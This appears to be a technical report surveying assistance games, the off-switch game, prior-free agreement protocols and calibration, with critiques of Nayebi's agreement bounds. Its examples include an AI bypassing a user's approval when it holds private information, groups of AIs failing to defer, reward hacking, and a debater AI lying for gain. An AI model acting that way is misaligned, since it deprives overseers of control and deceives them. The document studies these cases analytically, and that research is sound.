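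But the robot may be wrong to assume that the human is teaching. Suppose the human wants the second shape 90% of the time and starts in either place at random when building it. If each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one, the ordinary robot averages 1.8 points by always building the second shape. The robot that expects teaching averages 1.1, because it misreads the human in half of the second-shape cases. Lazarski and Fisac respond to an earlier criticism of this kind by arguing that their robot at least responds more to what the human does, which gives the human more control over the outcome.

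If the human and the AI follow the same plan, the expected loss from choosing that plan with the wrong prior is bounded. Suppose total reward always lies between 0 and V, and two priors differ by at most δ in the probability they give to any event. Then the expected reward from any fixed pair of strategies differs by at most δV between the two priors. The wrong prior can overestimate a bad pair by up to δV and underestimate the best pair by up to δV, so choosing by it lowers expected reward by at most 2δV. With an error of one percentage point, the expected loss is at most 2% of the maximum reward. The bound applies to the average, so the AI may still do very badly for people with a rare goal.

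No such bound holds if the human and the AI work out their plans separately from different priors. For example, a human wants either tea or coffee, and can tell the AI which only by pressing a red or a green button. The right drink is worth 1, and pressing red is worth an extra 0.01 because it is closer. The best plan is to use red for whichever drink is more likely. If the human's prior for tea is 51% and the AI's is 49%, the human uses red for tea and the AI takes red to mean coffee, so the human gets the wrong drink every time. The same happens at 50.01% and 49.99%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume perfect coordination in advance, which would rule this out.

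### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept the shared goal, the common prior and the rational human. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code for the job. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

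| Operating system (known to the user) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user then does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. In the best pair of strategies, the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. An AI with exactly the same reward as the user therefore bypasses the user on legacy code.

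This result holds even if the prior is moderately wrong. If the two code types are still equally likely, running legacy code without asking remains best as long as the probability of version 1.0 is above 1/4. Below that, the AI should discard legacy code, again without asking.

If the AI could say which type of code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without lowering the average payoff if it can send the user everything it has observed, or if the user already has all the AI's relevant information. The shared goal matters here because it gives the AI a reason to report truthfully.

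Partly closing the information gap between the user and the AI can make the AI ask the user less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the full number, the AI asks about only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, because the user can now infer the type of code from being asked. Garber and colleagues found similar effects from giving the AI less information, and from letting it send slightly more messages but not enough to report everything. They found these effects even when the user draws no conclusions from being asked. They leave open what happens if the human and the AI have different priors over the state.

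### Several humans or several AIs

An AI that serves several people cannot share a reward with each of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that watches people choose for themselves and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. In this setting, people may have a reason to mislead the AI.

For instance, suppose Alice values three options at 10, 6 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 5 and 12. If Alice shows her true preferences, the totals are 10, 11 and 12, so the AI picks the third option and she gets nothing from it. If she instead chooses the second option on her own turn, imitating someone who values the options at 0, 10 and 0, the AI calculates totals of 0, 15 and 12 and picks the second option. She loses 4 on her own turn and gains 6 on the AI's, so she does better by misleading it. If she had two turns of her own before the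 AI's one, she would lose 8 to gain 6 and would do better by being honest. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that people reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions.

Several AIs together may fail to defer, even if all of them share the human's goal. Agrawal and colleagues consider AIs that may have different beliefs about the same payoff. If the effects of the AIs' actions add up, a group defers whenever each member would defer alone. Otherwise it may not. With σ = 10 and β = 5, an AI that expects its action to be worth 4 defers. If two such AIs share a bonus of 8 when both act, each expects its own action to add 12 if the other acts. This is above the limit of 10, so both acting is an equilibrium, although either AI would defer if it were alone.

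### Learning to help without a prior

An assistance game that repeats many times does not need a prior over the human's values. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human has a possibly different preference in each of T rounds. The AI sees the human's action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies chosen with all the preferences known in advance. It gives efficient learning rules for both players that achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that total, minus a shortfall. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4), or roughly as 1/√T if the players start with a shared code linking sequences of human actions to AI strategies.

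The 63% figure comes from treating the AI's strategy as a menu that pairs each human action with a fixed AI response, from which the human can choose the best pair. Adding a pair helps less the more good ones the menu already contains, and efficient algorithms for problems of this kind can guarantee 63% of the best possible value. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for this problem unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

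This guarantee doesn't use a prior, so an incorrect one cannot undermine it. It still assumes a shared reward and a sequence of preferences that nature fixes before play begins, so the preferences cannot change in response to what the AI does. The AI must also observe the reward after every round, but feedback on medical treatments may never come.

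## An agreement framework that drops the common prior

Nearly all the guarantees for assistance games assume one prior that both players know, and some fail completely when the players plan from slightly different priors. Nayebi lets the priors differ and asks how much the parties must communicate before their estimates match. The framework is called ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, after the four numbers that define a problem.

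### Objectives, agents and prior distance

A problem in this framework has these parts:

- M objectives, each of which gives every state a number between 0 and 1;
- N agents, some human and some AI;
- up to D possible states for each objective;
- a prior and a knowledge partition for each agent, with no requirement that the priors match;
- rounds in which agents announce their estimates and discard the states that the announcements rule out.

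In Nayebi's illustration, the objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. The agents are human raters and AIs, their messages are ratings, and a state is a prompt together with what the AI does in response. The agents succeed if, for every objective f and every pair of agents i and k,

> Pr( |Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

where Eᵢ[f] is agent i's estimate of f, given its own prior and everything it has learned. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, any two raters must be within five points of each other on how harmless an answer is, with probability above 90%. The same formula can express agreement about what to do, if f is 1 in the states where some action is best and 0 elsewhere.

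Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are by adding up the differences between the probabilities they give to each state. This *prior distance*, written ν, is 0 for identical priors and 2 for priors that have no possible state in common. For the doctor who puts tuberculosis at 10% and the AI that puts it at 1%, ν is 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.18. Before any evidence arrives, two agents' estimates of the same objective can differ by at most ν/2, which is nine percentage points here.

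*Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) introduced the measure in a more general form. Many priors may lead to the same present beliefs, so Hellman considers all the priors that would give each party its present beliefs and takes the distance between the parties' closest priors. The distance is zero exactly when a single prior could explain everyone's present beliefs. The distance also limits how much two people can both expect to gain from a bet. In the sealed-box example, one person's prior for a red ball was 0.9 and the other's was 0.1, so ν is 1.6. Each expected to gain 80 cents from a one-dollar bet, and the two gains add up to 1.6 dollars, which equals ν.

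### How a common prior can appear

In Nayebi's algorithm, the agents first exchange estimates until some single prior would explain all their current beliefs. They then continue as if they had started from that prior, and Aaronson's theorem bounds how long they will take to agree.

Talking can produce a common prior even though nobody's original prior changes, because an agent's beliefs constrain what its prior could be less when its evidence is finer. Suppose the human and the AI have different priors in Aumann's four-state example, with the same partitions as before ({1, 2} and {3, 4} for the human, {1, 2, 3} and {4} for the AI).

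| State | Human's prior | AI's prior | Constructed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 30% | 21.4% |

At first no single prior can explain both parties' beliefs, because the human considers state 1 four times as likely as state 2, while the AI considers it a quarter as likely. Now suppose the AI learns to tell state 1 from the other states, so that its groups are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. It no longer has to compare states 1 and 2, and the only comparison left in its beliefs is that state 2 is twice as likely as state 3.

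A common prior now exists. To find it, we can give state 3 a weight of 1. The AI's beliefs then require a weight of 2 for state 2. The human's beliefs require a weight of 8 for state 1, four times that of state 2, and a weight of 3 for state 4, three times that of state 3. Dividing each weight by the total of 14 gives the prior in the last column of the table. A human who started from this prior and learned that the state was 1 or 2 would put 80% on state 1, as the actual human does.

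Neither party has to adopt the constructed prior or even find it reasonable. It gives each party's current beliefs in every group, and later messages only divide the groups further, so both parties will respond to every later message exactly as if they had held this prior all along.

The AI's extra piece of evidence was enough because of a counting condition that Hellman and the game theorist Dov Samet proved in a paper reprinted in the thesis. With N agents and D states, if the agents' partitions contain (N − 1)D + 1 groups in total, a common prior exists whatever beliefs the agents hold within their groups. The condition applies to *connected* partitions, in which no smaller set of states is common knowledge. If a message makes a smaller set common knowledge, the count applies to that set. In the example, two agents and four states require five groups. The parties had four at first, and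 five after the AI learned to recognise state 1.

With two agents, a drawing shows why the count works. Each group of either party is a dot, and each state is a line between the human's group and the AI's group that contain it. A connected drawing with D lines has at most D + 1 dots, and it has that many only if it contains no loops. Without loops, one can carry weights from group to group, as above, without returning to a state that already has a different weight. In the original partitions, states 1 and 2 both joined {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3}, which made a loop, and the human's and the AI's comparisons contradicted each other around it.

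Hellman and Samet call partitions that meet the condition *tight*. They also prove that, when finite partitions are not tight, combinations of beliefs with a common prior are rare, in the sense that almost any small change in someone's beliefs eliminates the common prior.

### The bound on messages

Each time an agent learns to tell more states apart, the total number of groups rises by at least one. The agents start with at least N groups between them, so they can need at most (N − 1)(D − 1) such refinements. Nayebi argues that agents who still disagree will produce a refinement within O(N) messages, meaning at most some constant times N, because news may have to travel all the way round a network of N agents. For one objective, this gives O(N²D) messages for the first stage. The whole conversation then takes

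> O( MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) )

messages. The high powers in the second term come from making a two-person result cover everyone. In the worst network, Aaronson's theorem gives O(N³/(δε)²) messages for a pair of agents to agree with the required probability. To make all pairs agree at once, Nayebi reduces the allowed chance of failure for each pair by a factor of N², which multiplies the bound by N⁴. Dividing the remaining chance of failure among M objectives adds a factor of M², and the agents then have to hold M conversations.

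For a doctor and an AI with one objective and with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the second term is 1.28 million, leaving out the unknown constants. The first term is larger once there are more than 320,000 states, and thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient make about a billion. Aaronson's bound for agents with a common prior has no factor of D, so that factor in Nayebi's bound comes from dropping the common prior. Nayebi also shows that two-bit messages like Aaronson's give the same bound as precise numbers.

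### Agents with limited computing power

These counts assume agents that can do any calculation instantly. Nayebi also studies agents that can only work out an objective's value in a given state and draw random states from any agent's prior. These agents estimate by sampling what ideal reasoners would say, and they add a little noise to their messages. They use a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently, to determine whether a common prior exists and to construct it if it does.

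The sampling is much harder. To interpret a message, an agent has to simulate what the speaker would have said in other states. That depends on earlier messages, which the agent must also simulate, so the samples form a tree that branches at every step of the conversation. The running time is therefore exponential in the number of messages. It is exponential in D for finding a common prior, and in a multiple of M²N⁷/(δε)² for the conversation that follows.

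Nayebi works out one case with two agents, one objective, and ε and δ both equal to 1/2. The case also requires that an outside observer have an advantage of at most 1/2 in telling the agents from ideal reasoners. The bound on the number of sampling and evaluation steps then has about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The agents in that example have a common prior, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of dropping that assumption. It is also an upper bound for only one way of imitating ideal reasoners. Agents might agree much faster without imitating them, as Collina and colleagues show using calibration.

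### When nobody has anything left to learn

The objections to the proofs below are original to this report, and each can be checked with a little arithmetic. The most serious objection is to the claim that agents who still disagree will soon learn something. Nayebi argues that if two agents disagree, one of them will receive a "surprising" message, which refines that agent's partition. The extended version, Nayebi (2025), contains the same inference.

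The two people with the sealed box are a counterexample to the theorem, which as stated covers them because it puts no lower limit on the agents' private evidence. There are two states, and each person's partition has a single group, which the announcements of 0.9 and 0.1 do not refine. The counting condition requires three groups, but the two people have only two between them, however long they talk. Nayebi's algorithm repeats its first stage until a common prior exists, so here it would never stop.

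The two would still disagree if they didn't know each other's priors at the start. Each would learn from the first announcement, but only about the other person. They could agree at once by both adopting 0.5, but Bayes's rule gives neither of them a reason to compromise.

The mistake is easy to make because people who share a prior and still disagree do have something left to learn. If their priors differ, the disagreement may come entirely from that difference, so this step of the proof relies on the common prior that the theorem is supposed to drop.

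The problem can also arise when both sides have evidence. The doctor and the AI that reached estimates of 1/2 and 1/12 from the same positive test will keep those estimates if neither has any other evidence, because each can predict everything the other will say.

Suppose instead that the AI has looked inside the sealed box. The AI now has two groups and the human has one, for a total of three, so a common prior exists. If the human began at 0.9 and the AI at 0.1, the common prior gives a red ball a probability of 0.9, the same as the human's own prior. The AI's original 0.1 no longer matters, because the AI knows the colour in either state. The two agree as soon as the AI announces what it saw.

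This suggests a correct version of the theorem: if the agents' private evidence is rich enough for the conversation to produce the required number of refinements, a common prior will exist and Aaronson's bound will apply to the rest of the conversation. Hellman's result is already conditional in this way, since it bounds how many refinements could be needed to reach a common prior but leaves open where they would come from. Nayebi's theorem requires the messages to supply them, but messages can only pass on evidence that an agent already has.

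### Whose probability

The agreement criterion requires success with probability above 1 − δ, but neither the conference paper nor Nayebi's extended version specifies whose prior defines this probability. Aaronson's theorem, which supplies the second stage, measures it under the common prior. When the first stage succeeds, that common prior is the constructed one, which may not be any agent's own prior.

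In the four-state example, suppose the conversation reaches agreement in every state except state 3. Under the constructed prior, the chance of failure is 7.1%, which meets a requirement of 10%. But the chance is 12.5% under the human's own prior and 20% under the AI's, so the guarantee fails under both.

With more states, the difference can be much larger. Suppose there are eleven. The human can tell apart the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on up to {9, 10}, and {11}. The AI can tell apart {1}, {2, 3} and so on up to {10, 11}. Each gives every one of its own six groups a probability of 1/6, and within every pair, both consider the lower-numbered state twice as likely as the other. There are twelve groups in total, so a common prior exists. But in that prior each state must be half as likely as the one before it, which gives state 11 a probability of 1 in 2,047. State 11 has a probability of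 1 in 6 in the human's own prior and 1 in 18 in the AI's.

The agents could make up for this by requiring a smaller chance of failure under the constructed prior, about δ/341 to guarantee at most δ under the human's prior. Under Aaronson's two-party bound of 1/(δε²), that means up to about 341 times as many messages. This factor depends on the priors, but Nayebi's bound on the number of messages has no term for how different the priors are.

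### What the lower bounds measure

Nayebi also proves lower bounds on the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case. The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times".

| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | Ω(MN²[ν + log(1/ε)]) |
| Those that first construct a common prior from tight partitions, and in which each bit favours one state over another by at most a fixed factor | Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) |

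The lower bound for all protocols does not measure how much extra communication differing priors require. In the extended version, Nayebi proves the bound with an example in which every agent privately sees a number and the objective depends on the sum. All the agents have the same uniform prior over these numbers, so ν is zero. The bits in the bound are needed to share private evidence, which agents have to do even with a common prior.

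The factor of N² is also doubtful. The proof adds up the bits needed by every pair of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. Suppose each of 100 agents sees a number between 0 and 1, and they need to agree on the sum to within 0.001. Ninety-nine of them can send their numbers to the hundredth, who sends the total back to each. Eighteen bits per message are precise enough, so this takes 2 × 99 × 18, or 3,564 bits. Adding up about ten bits for each of the 4,950 pairs would give 49,500. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the bits exchanged but quadruples the sum over pairs.

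The framework also requires objectives to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by N meets this requirement but makes the problem easier. Two agents' opening estimates of the average of N numbers differ by at most 1/N, so with a hundred agents they start within one percentage point of each other.

Aaronson's theorem for N agents, which Nayebi uses for the upper bound, makes it unlikely that a cleverer example could restore the N² if the agents have a common prior. If every agent talks to one central agent, each pair agrees with the required probability after a number of messages proportional to N, for fixed ε and δ. If two-bit messages work as well in this network as Nayebi finds in general, no example with a common prior can require N² bits once the group is large enough.

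The other two bounds do contain ν. In the second row of the table, ν makes almost no difference because the theorem assumes it is at most 1. When ε is 1/2 or less, log₂(1/ε) is at least 1, so adding ν at most doubles the bound, and a lower bound of this kind ignores constant factors.

The last row is more striking because it multiplies ν by the number of states, but it assumes that the agents' partitions are tight from the start. By Hellman and Samet's theorem, there is then a common prior that explains everyone's beliefs before anyone speaks. The distance between the agents is therefore already zero in Hellman's sense, and ν can be positive only if it compares the priors they originally held. The bound also fixes those priors before the choice of protocol, so the protocol's designer could calculate the constructed prior in advance and build it in, which makes the extra Dν bits seem unnecessary.

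The published bounds don't measure how many bits two parties must exchange to agree without a common prior. The number could still be large, and the two people with the box can't agree however many bits they exchange.

### Short lists of values and rare disasters

Because the bounds grow with M, Nayebi advises people to agree on a small set of values for AI systems rather than try to encode all human values. Nayebi suggests that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, could be such a set, and develops the idea in a separate paper.

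The dependence on M is more plausible than the dependence on N², since M unrelated questions should take about M times as much communication as one. But growth in proportion to M is slow. Even if we accept the bound and leave out its constant, a human and an AI that had to agree on a million separate values to within 1% would need about 27 million bits, or a little over three megabytes. The amount of communication becomes enormous only if the number of values does. Nayebi's example is an objective for every state, so if thirty yes-or-no facts described a state, there would be about a billion objectives. Human values may be numerous without being unrelated, because someone who learns that a person objects to theft also learns something about that person's attitude to fraud.

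Nayebi summarised the results on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and a reader there made a related objection. Human values may be complex, but a language model might learn almost all of them during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous quantity of human text. People would then only have to specify which part of what it has learned the model should act on, and that instruction might be short.

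Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities. Somebody has to distinguish those possibilities during pretraining, so the bound applies at whatever stage the bits are supplied. The reader accepted this but answered that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

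Both are right on their own terms, but the reader's point matters more for the practical advice. The theorem concerns the number of bits. If most of them can come from existing text, a long list of values need not be hard to communicate, and the scarce resource is the human judgement needed to specify the pointer and check it. The theorem doesn't estimate how much judgement that takes.

Nayebi also concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" when there are many states and agents can take only a limited number of samples. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a stated objective in a way that people did not want. If an AI misbehaves in one state in a million, 100,000 random tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time. To make this formal, Nayebi considers two priors that differ by a small amount ν and shows that agents who learn by sampling need at least about 1/ν samples before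 they start to talk. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

Yet a difference this small hardly affects agreement as the framework defines it. If ν is one in a million, the agents' initial estimates of any objective differ by at most one in two million, which satisfies any ordinary ε before they draw any samples. The argument is therefore better read as a warning about the criterion, since two parties can agree closely on an average while holding very different views about a rare disaster. Calling reward hacking "inevitable" also goes too far. Limited testing cannot rule it out everywhere, but whether an AI exploits an untested state depends on the AI.

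The advice Nayebi derives from the result doesn't depend on the stronger claim. Testers should concentrate on the situations where failure would do most harm, deliberately search for bad cases, and set separate limits on ε and δ for each kind of case. For example, a hospital could test an AI's advice on drug overdoses separately, using only overdose questions, even though these might be just one in 10,000 questions overall.

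### Debate and assistance games as special cases

In a short LessWrong reference entry, *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement*, Nayebi (2025) describes the framework as encompassing both debate and assistance games. The conference paper compares eight frameworks on ten features, such as allowing many agents, tolerating noise and not requiring a common prior, and only Nayebi's has all ten. But having all ten features does not mean that a framework's theorems imply the theorems about debate.

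The main theorem about a debate protocol is that a debater with a false claim will lose even if it lies, whereas Nayebi assumes that agents report their estimates honestly. Suppose the AI has looked in the box, found no red ball, and gains if the human believes there is one. If it says there is one, a human who trusts its messages will accept this, and their announced estimates will match even though the AI's real estimate is zero. A theorem about honest agents cannot rule this out, and Nayebi does not claim that it can.

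In an assistance game, success depends on what the robot does rather than on whether it and the human agree. In the paperclip game, a human who makes one item of each kind tells the robot enough to choose the best action, though the robot's estimate of θ may still be off by several percentage points. If f is defined as whether fifty of each is the best choice, the human and robot agree on f, so the agreement framework can describe the outcome. But it doesn't explain why the human would choose an informative action, which in the assistance game follows from the shared reward.

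The agents must also have common knowledge of each other's partitions, since a listener who doesn't know which states the speaker can tell apart cannot infer what an announcement rules out. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) relaxes a related assumption, bounding the gap between two people's estimates when the estimates are only approximately common knowledge. Nayebi's requirement is about what the agents could find out, which is harder to establish for an AI whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The version for agents with limited computing power replaces common knowledge of partitions with the ability to sample from the other agents' priors. An AI might be able to do that for a person it had studied closely, but a doctor has no obvious way to sample from an AI's prior.

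Finally, the objectives are set by the problem, not by the agents. Each f assigns the same number to a state whichever agent is estimating it, so the agents can disagree about how large f is likely to be but not about what f measures. Suppose one objective is the patient's recovery and another is the profit of the company that built the AI. After an honest conversation, the doctor and the AI agree that a rival company's drug cures 80% of patients and the company's own drug cures 60%, and they agree on the profit from each. They have reached agreement on both objectives with ε = 0, but the doctor still wants to prescribe the rival's drug and the AI may still want the doctor to prescribe the company's own.

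## Calibration as a replacement for a common prior

The two people with the sealed box never agree, because neither has any evidence to offer. Suppose they instead face a new box every day, each announce the probability of a red ball inside, and then open it. If 30 of the first 100 boxes contain a red ball, the person who always says 0.9 and the person who always says 0.1 can both see that their forecasts are wrong and have reason to move towards 0.3. They can do this without knowing anything about each other's priors.

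*Tractable Agreement Protocols*, the paper by Collina and colleagues with the doctor and the diagnostic AI, proves a theorem based on this idea. The theorem replaces the common prior with a condition on each party's track record, which anyone who has the records can check.

### A condition on track records

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, even if they know nothing else about the weather.

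*Conversation calibration* is stricter because it also requires a party's forecasts to be right on average within each group of occasions on which the other party has just said the same thing. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, then among the patients for whom the AI said 30% and the doctor then replied 70%, 70% have the disease.

The condition applies only to each message and the one before it. An ideal reasoner would be right on average given the whole conversation, but nobody could check that from records because there are too many possible conversations. With forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, there are about 26 billion possible conversations of ten messages, compared with 121 possible pairs of messages.

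### Why the conversation ends

The AI and the doctor take turns giving forecasts until two successive ones are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome, and the next patient arrives.

Suppose the AI gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the disease, the doctor replies 70%, and 70 of the patients have it. The AI's average squared error on these patients is 0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3², or 0.37. The doctor's is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the gap between 30% and 70%. In general, if the true frequency is v, replacing a forecast of v′ with v lowers the average squared error by (v − v′)².

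So whenever a calibrated reply differs from the previous message by at least ε, it lowers the average squared error on those days by at least ε². If the parties still disagree after some round on more than a share δ of all days, that round lowered the average squared error over all days by more than ε²δ. This average starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so this can happen in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

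With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the parties therefore come within ten percentage points of each other in at most 2,000 rounds on all but 5% of days. This bound has the same rate as Aaronson's, but it uses errors on real outcomes instead of averages under a common prior. The 2,000 figure assumes perfect calibration, which takes an unlimited number of days. For a long but finite series of days, the published bound is 4,000 rounds.

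The worst case of 2,000 messages about one patient is impractical for a doctor, but it requires opening forecasts that are confidently wrong almost every time. If the AI instead opened with a forecast of 50% for every patient, its average squared error would start at 0.25, and perfectly calibrated parties would need at most 500 rounds.

The proof also shows that the final forecasts are on average at least as accurate as either party's first one, because a conversation can be long only if the messages keep reducing the error. A doctor and an AI who always averaged their forecasts would agree much sooner, but they would say 50% for a group in which 70% have the disease.

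### Reasoners with a correct prior

A person who updates by Bayes's rule from a correct prior meets the calibration condition automatically. Suppose the patient's condition is redrawn at random after each message, using the person's current probabilities. Because the prior is correct, redrawing does not change how often any combination of messages and outcomes occurs. The person's forecast is then the true probability for that draw, so it is right on average whatever the other party has said.

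The prior has to be correct, though. In the tuberculosis example, the doctor and the AI both followed Bayes's rule, but after the same positive test the doctor put the probability of disease at 1/2 and the AI put it at 1/12. If one in ten people in the district has the disease, half of the patients who test positive have it, and the AI is badly calibrated. After a few hundred local patients, the AI could see this in its records and correct its forecasts to about 1/2 without learning the doctor's prior.

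Collina and colleagues also derive a result about a single conversation between two ideal reasoners with a common, correct prior. They imagine the pair discussing an endless series of independent cases, one per day. The first conversation is no different from the others on average, so a guarantee about the share of days on which the pair agree becomes a guarantee about the probability that they agree on the first day within 3/(ε²δ) messages. This matches Aaronson's result up to a constant factor.

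### How to become calibrated

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing how outcomes arise, for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. Collina and colleagues use a simple calibration method by Eshwar Arunachaleswaran and others.

For a series of T days, the forecaster uses only values spaced 1/√T apart. For each value it keeps a running total of forecast minus outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Each day it finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a total of zero or less and the upper with a total of zero or more, and announces either one. If the event happens, it records the day under the upper value, whose total then falls. Otherwise it records the day under the lower value, whose total rises, so every total stays between −1 and 1. Some set of changes totalling at most 2√T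 + 1 would therefore make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Over 10,000 days that is 201, or about two percentage points per forecast on average.

To become conversation-calibrated, the AI runs a separate copy of this method for each round and each range of the doctor's last message. The AI's evidence about the patient then affects only its opening forecast. Its later forecasts depend only on the doctor's last message and on past outcomes in similar conversations. The AI and the doctor will agree without losing accuracy, but the AI may never use what it knows about this patient to answer the doctor.

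Running so many copies takes a lot of data. Collina and colleagues prove that a number of days proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³) is enough for agreement within ε on all but a fraction δ of days. If each day in the model stands for one patient, then for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is eight billion patients before constant factors, or 22,000 years of data from a hospital that sees a thousand patients a day. For agreement within 25 percentage points on three quarters of days, the figure is about 262,000 patients, again before constant factors, or nine months of data from the same hospital.

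Much less data can help in practice. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two language-model agents different halves of a small maze and had them exchange messages about the next move. With three of the four models tested, agents that exchanged stated probabilities did no better than agents that exchanged only their preferred moves. The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the right answers from 100 other mazes. The correction at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds.

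Part of that gain came from removing a crude bias towards moving up or left. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Overruling every forecast that favoured up or left worked about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

### Recommendations instead of numbers

A doctor may find it more natural to recommend a treatment than to state a probability. In a second version of the protocol, each party announces the action it considers best. They stop when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own. The forecasts behind the recommendations must be right on average for each pair of recommendations.

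If the doctor expects a different treatment to be better by more than ε, then on average over such cases it is better by that much. The gain per disagreement is now ε instead of ε², so the bound falls to about 1/(εδ), or 200 rounds in the example. With two treatments and an outcome described by one number, about 1.3 million days are enough, again ignoring constant factors. This version of the theorem doesn't need a common prior, but both parties must still rank treatments by the same utility function, the doctor's.

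Recommendations can also hide useful evidence. Shi and colleagues give an abstract example that can be applied to a doctor and an AI deciding whether to treat a patient. They should treat if disease is more likely than not. The doctor's first finding puts the probability at 70%, and the AI's finding lowers it to 55%. The doctor also has a second finding, whose meaning depends on the AI's finding. In this case, it lowers the probability to 45%.

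If they exchange probabilities, the doctor hears 55%, works out what the AI saw, and correctly decides against treatment. If they exchange recommendations, both say "treat". The doctor learns nothing, because the AI would have said the same if its finding had raised the probability to 85%. In the full example, exchanging recommendations leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

### When agreement uses all the evidence

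Calibrated parties can agree without finding the answer. In the earlier example, where the disease is present exactly when the two test results differ, both parties always forecast 50% and are perfectly calibrated. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ask when the forecast that the parties agree on is as accurate as one made from their pooled evidence.

The first step is to strengthen the condition on track records. Suppose each party has a set of forecasting rules that use its own evidence, such as weighted sums of its measurements. The party has no *conversation swap regret* if, for any v and v′, none of these rules would have had a lower squared error than its own forecasts on the days when it said v after its partner said v′. If the only rules are constant forecasts, this is the same as conversation calibration.

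The theorem also needs a *weak learning condition*. Whenever some rule that uses the pooled evidence beats a constant forecast, some rule that uses only one party's evidence must also beat it, if only slightly. Weighted sums meet this condition because the covariance of a sum with the outcome is the sum of the covariances. If a weighted sum of the doctor's and the AI's measurements predicts the outcome, at least one party's measurements must predict it to some extent on their own.

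If a weighted sum of all the evidence could improve on the forecast for the days when the two parties settle on 40%, one party could also improve on it using only its own measurements. But then that party would have swap regret. So over time the final forecasts are as accurate as the best weighted sum of the pooled evidence, although neither party sees the other's measurements. In the case of false consensus, the best weighted sum is the constant 50%, so the theorem still holds but only guarantees forecasts as accurate as always saying 50%, which isn't useful.

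Collina and colleagues show that this approach needs the weak learning condition. For any sets of rules that violate it, there are cases where neither party has swap regret but a pooled rule does better. The condition is less restrictive than an earlier one from Frongillo and colleagues, who required the parties' evidence to be *substitutes*, meaning roughly that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other.

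Even that earlier condition has to hold in a strong form. Suppose two laboratories handle the tests, and both parties know which one handled a given patient's. At one, the doctor's and the AI's results differ 10% of the time, and at the other 90%. The disease is again present exactly when they differ. Most of the useful information is which laboratory handled the tests, and both parties already know that, so the evidence counts as substitutes in a weak sense. They immediately agree that the probability of disease is 10% or 90%, depending on the laboratory, but pooling their results would have told them for certain whether the patient had it.

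The parties also need to respond to each other's forecasts, not just combine their opening ones. Suppose a scan shows one spot if the patient has the disease and another if the patient has an old scar. Half of patients have the disease and, independently, half have a scar. The AI sees only the number of spots, and the doctor knows from the records whether there is a scar. If there is one spot, the AI says 50%. The doctor's opening forecast is always 50%, so no formula can recover the answer from those two numbers. But if the doctor hears the AI's 50% before replying, the doctor can infer that there is one spot and use the records to tell whether it comes from the scar or the disease.

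### Contracts between parties with different goals

Economists have replaced the common prior in a similar way for parties who want different things. In a *principal-agent problem*, the principal sets the terms and the agent decides how to respond. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) uses the example of a drug company that designs a trial and a regulator that decides on approval. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, but the company wants every drug approved.

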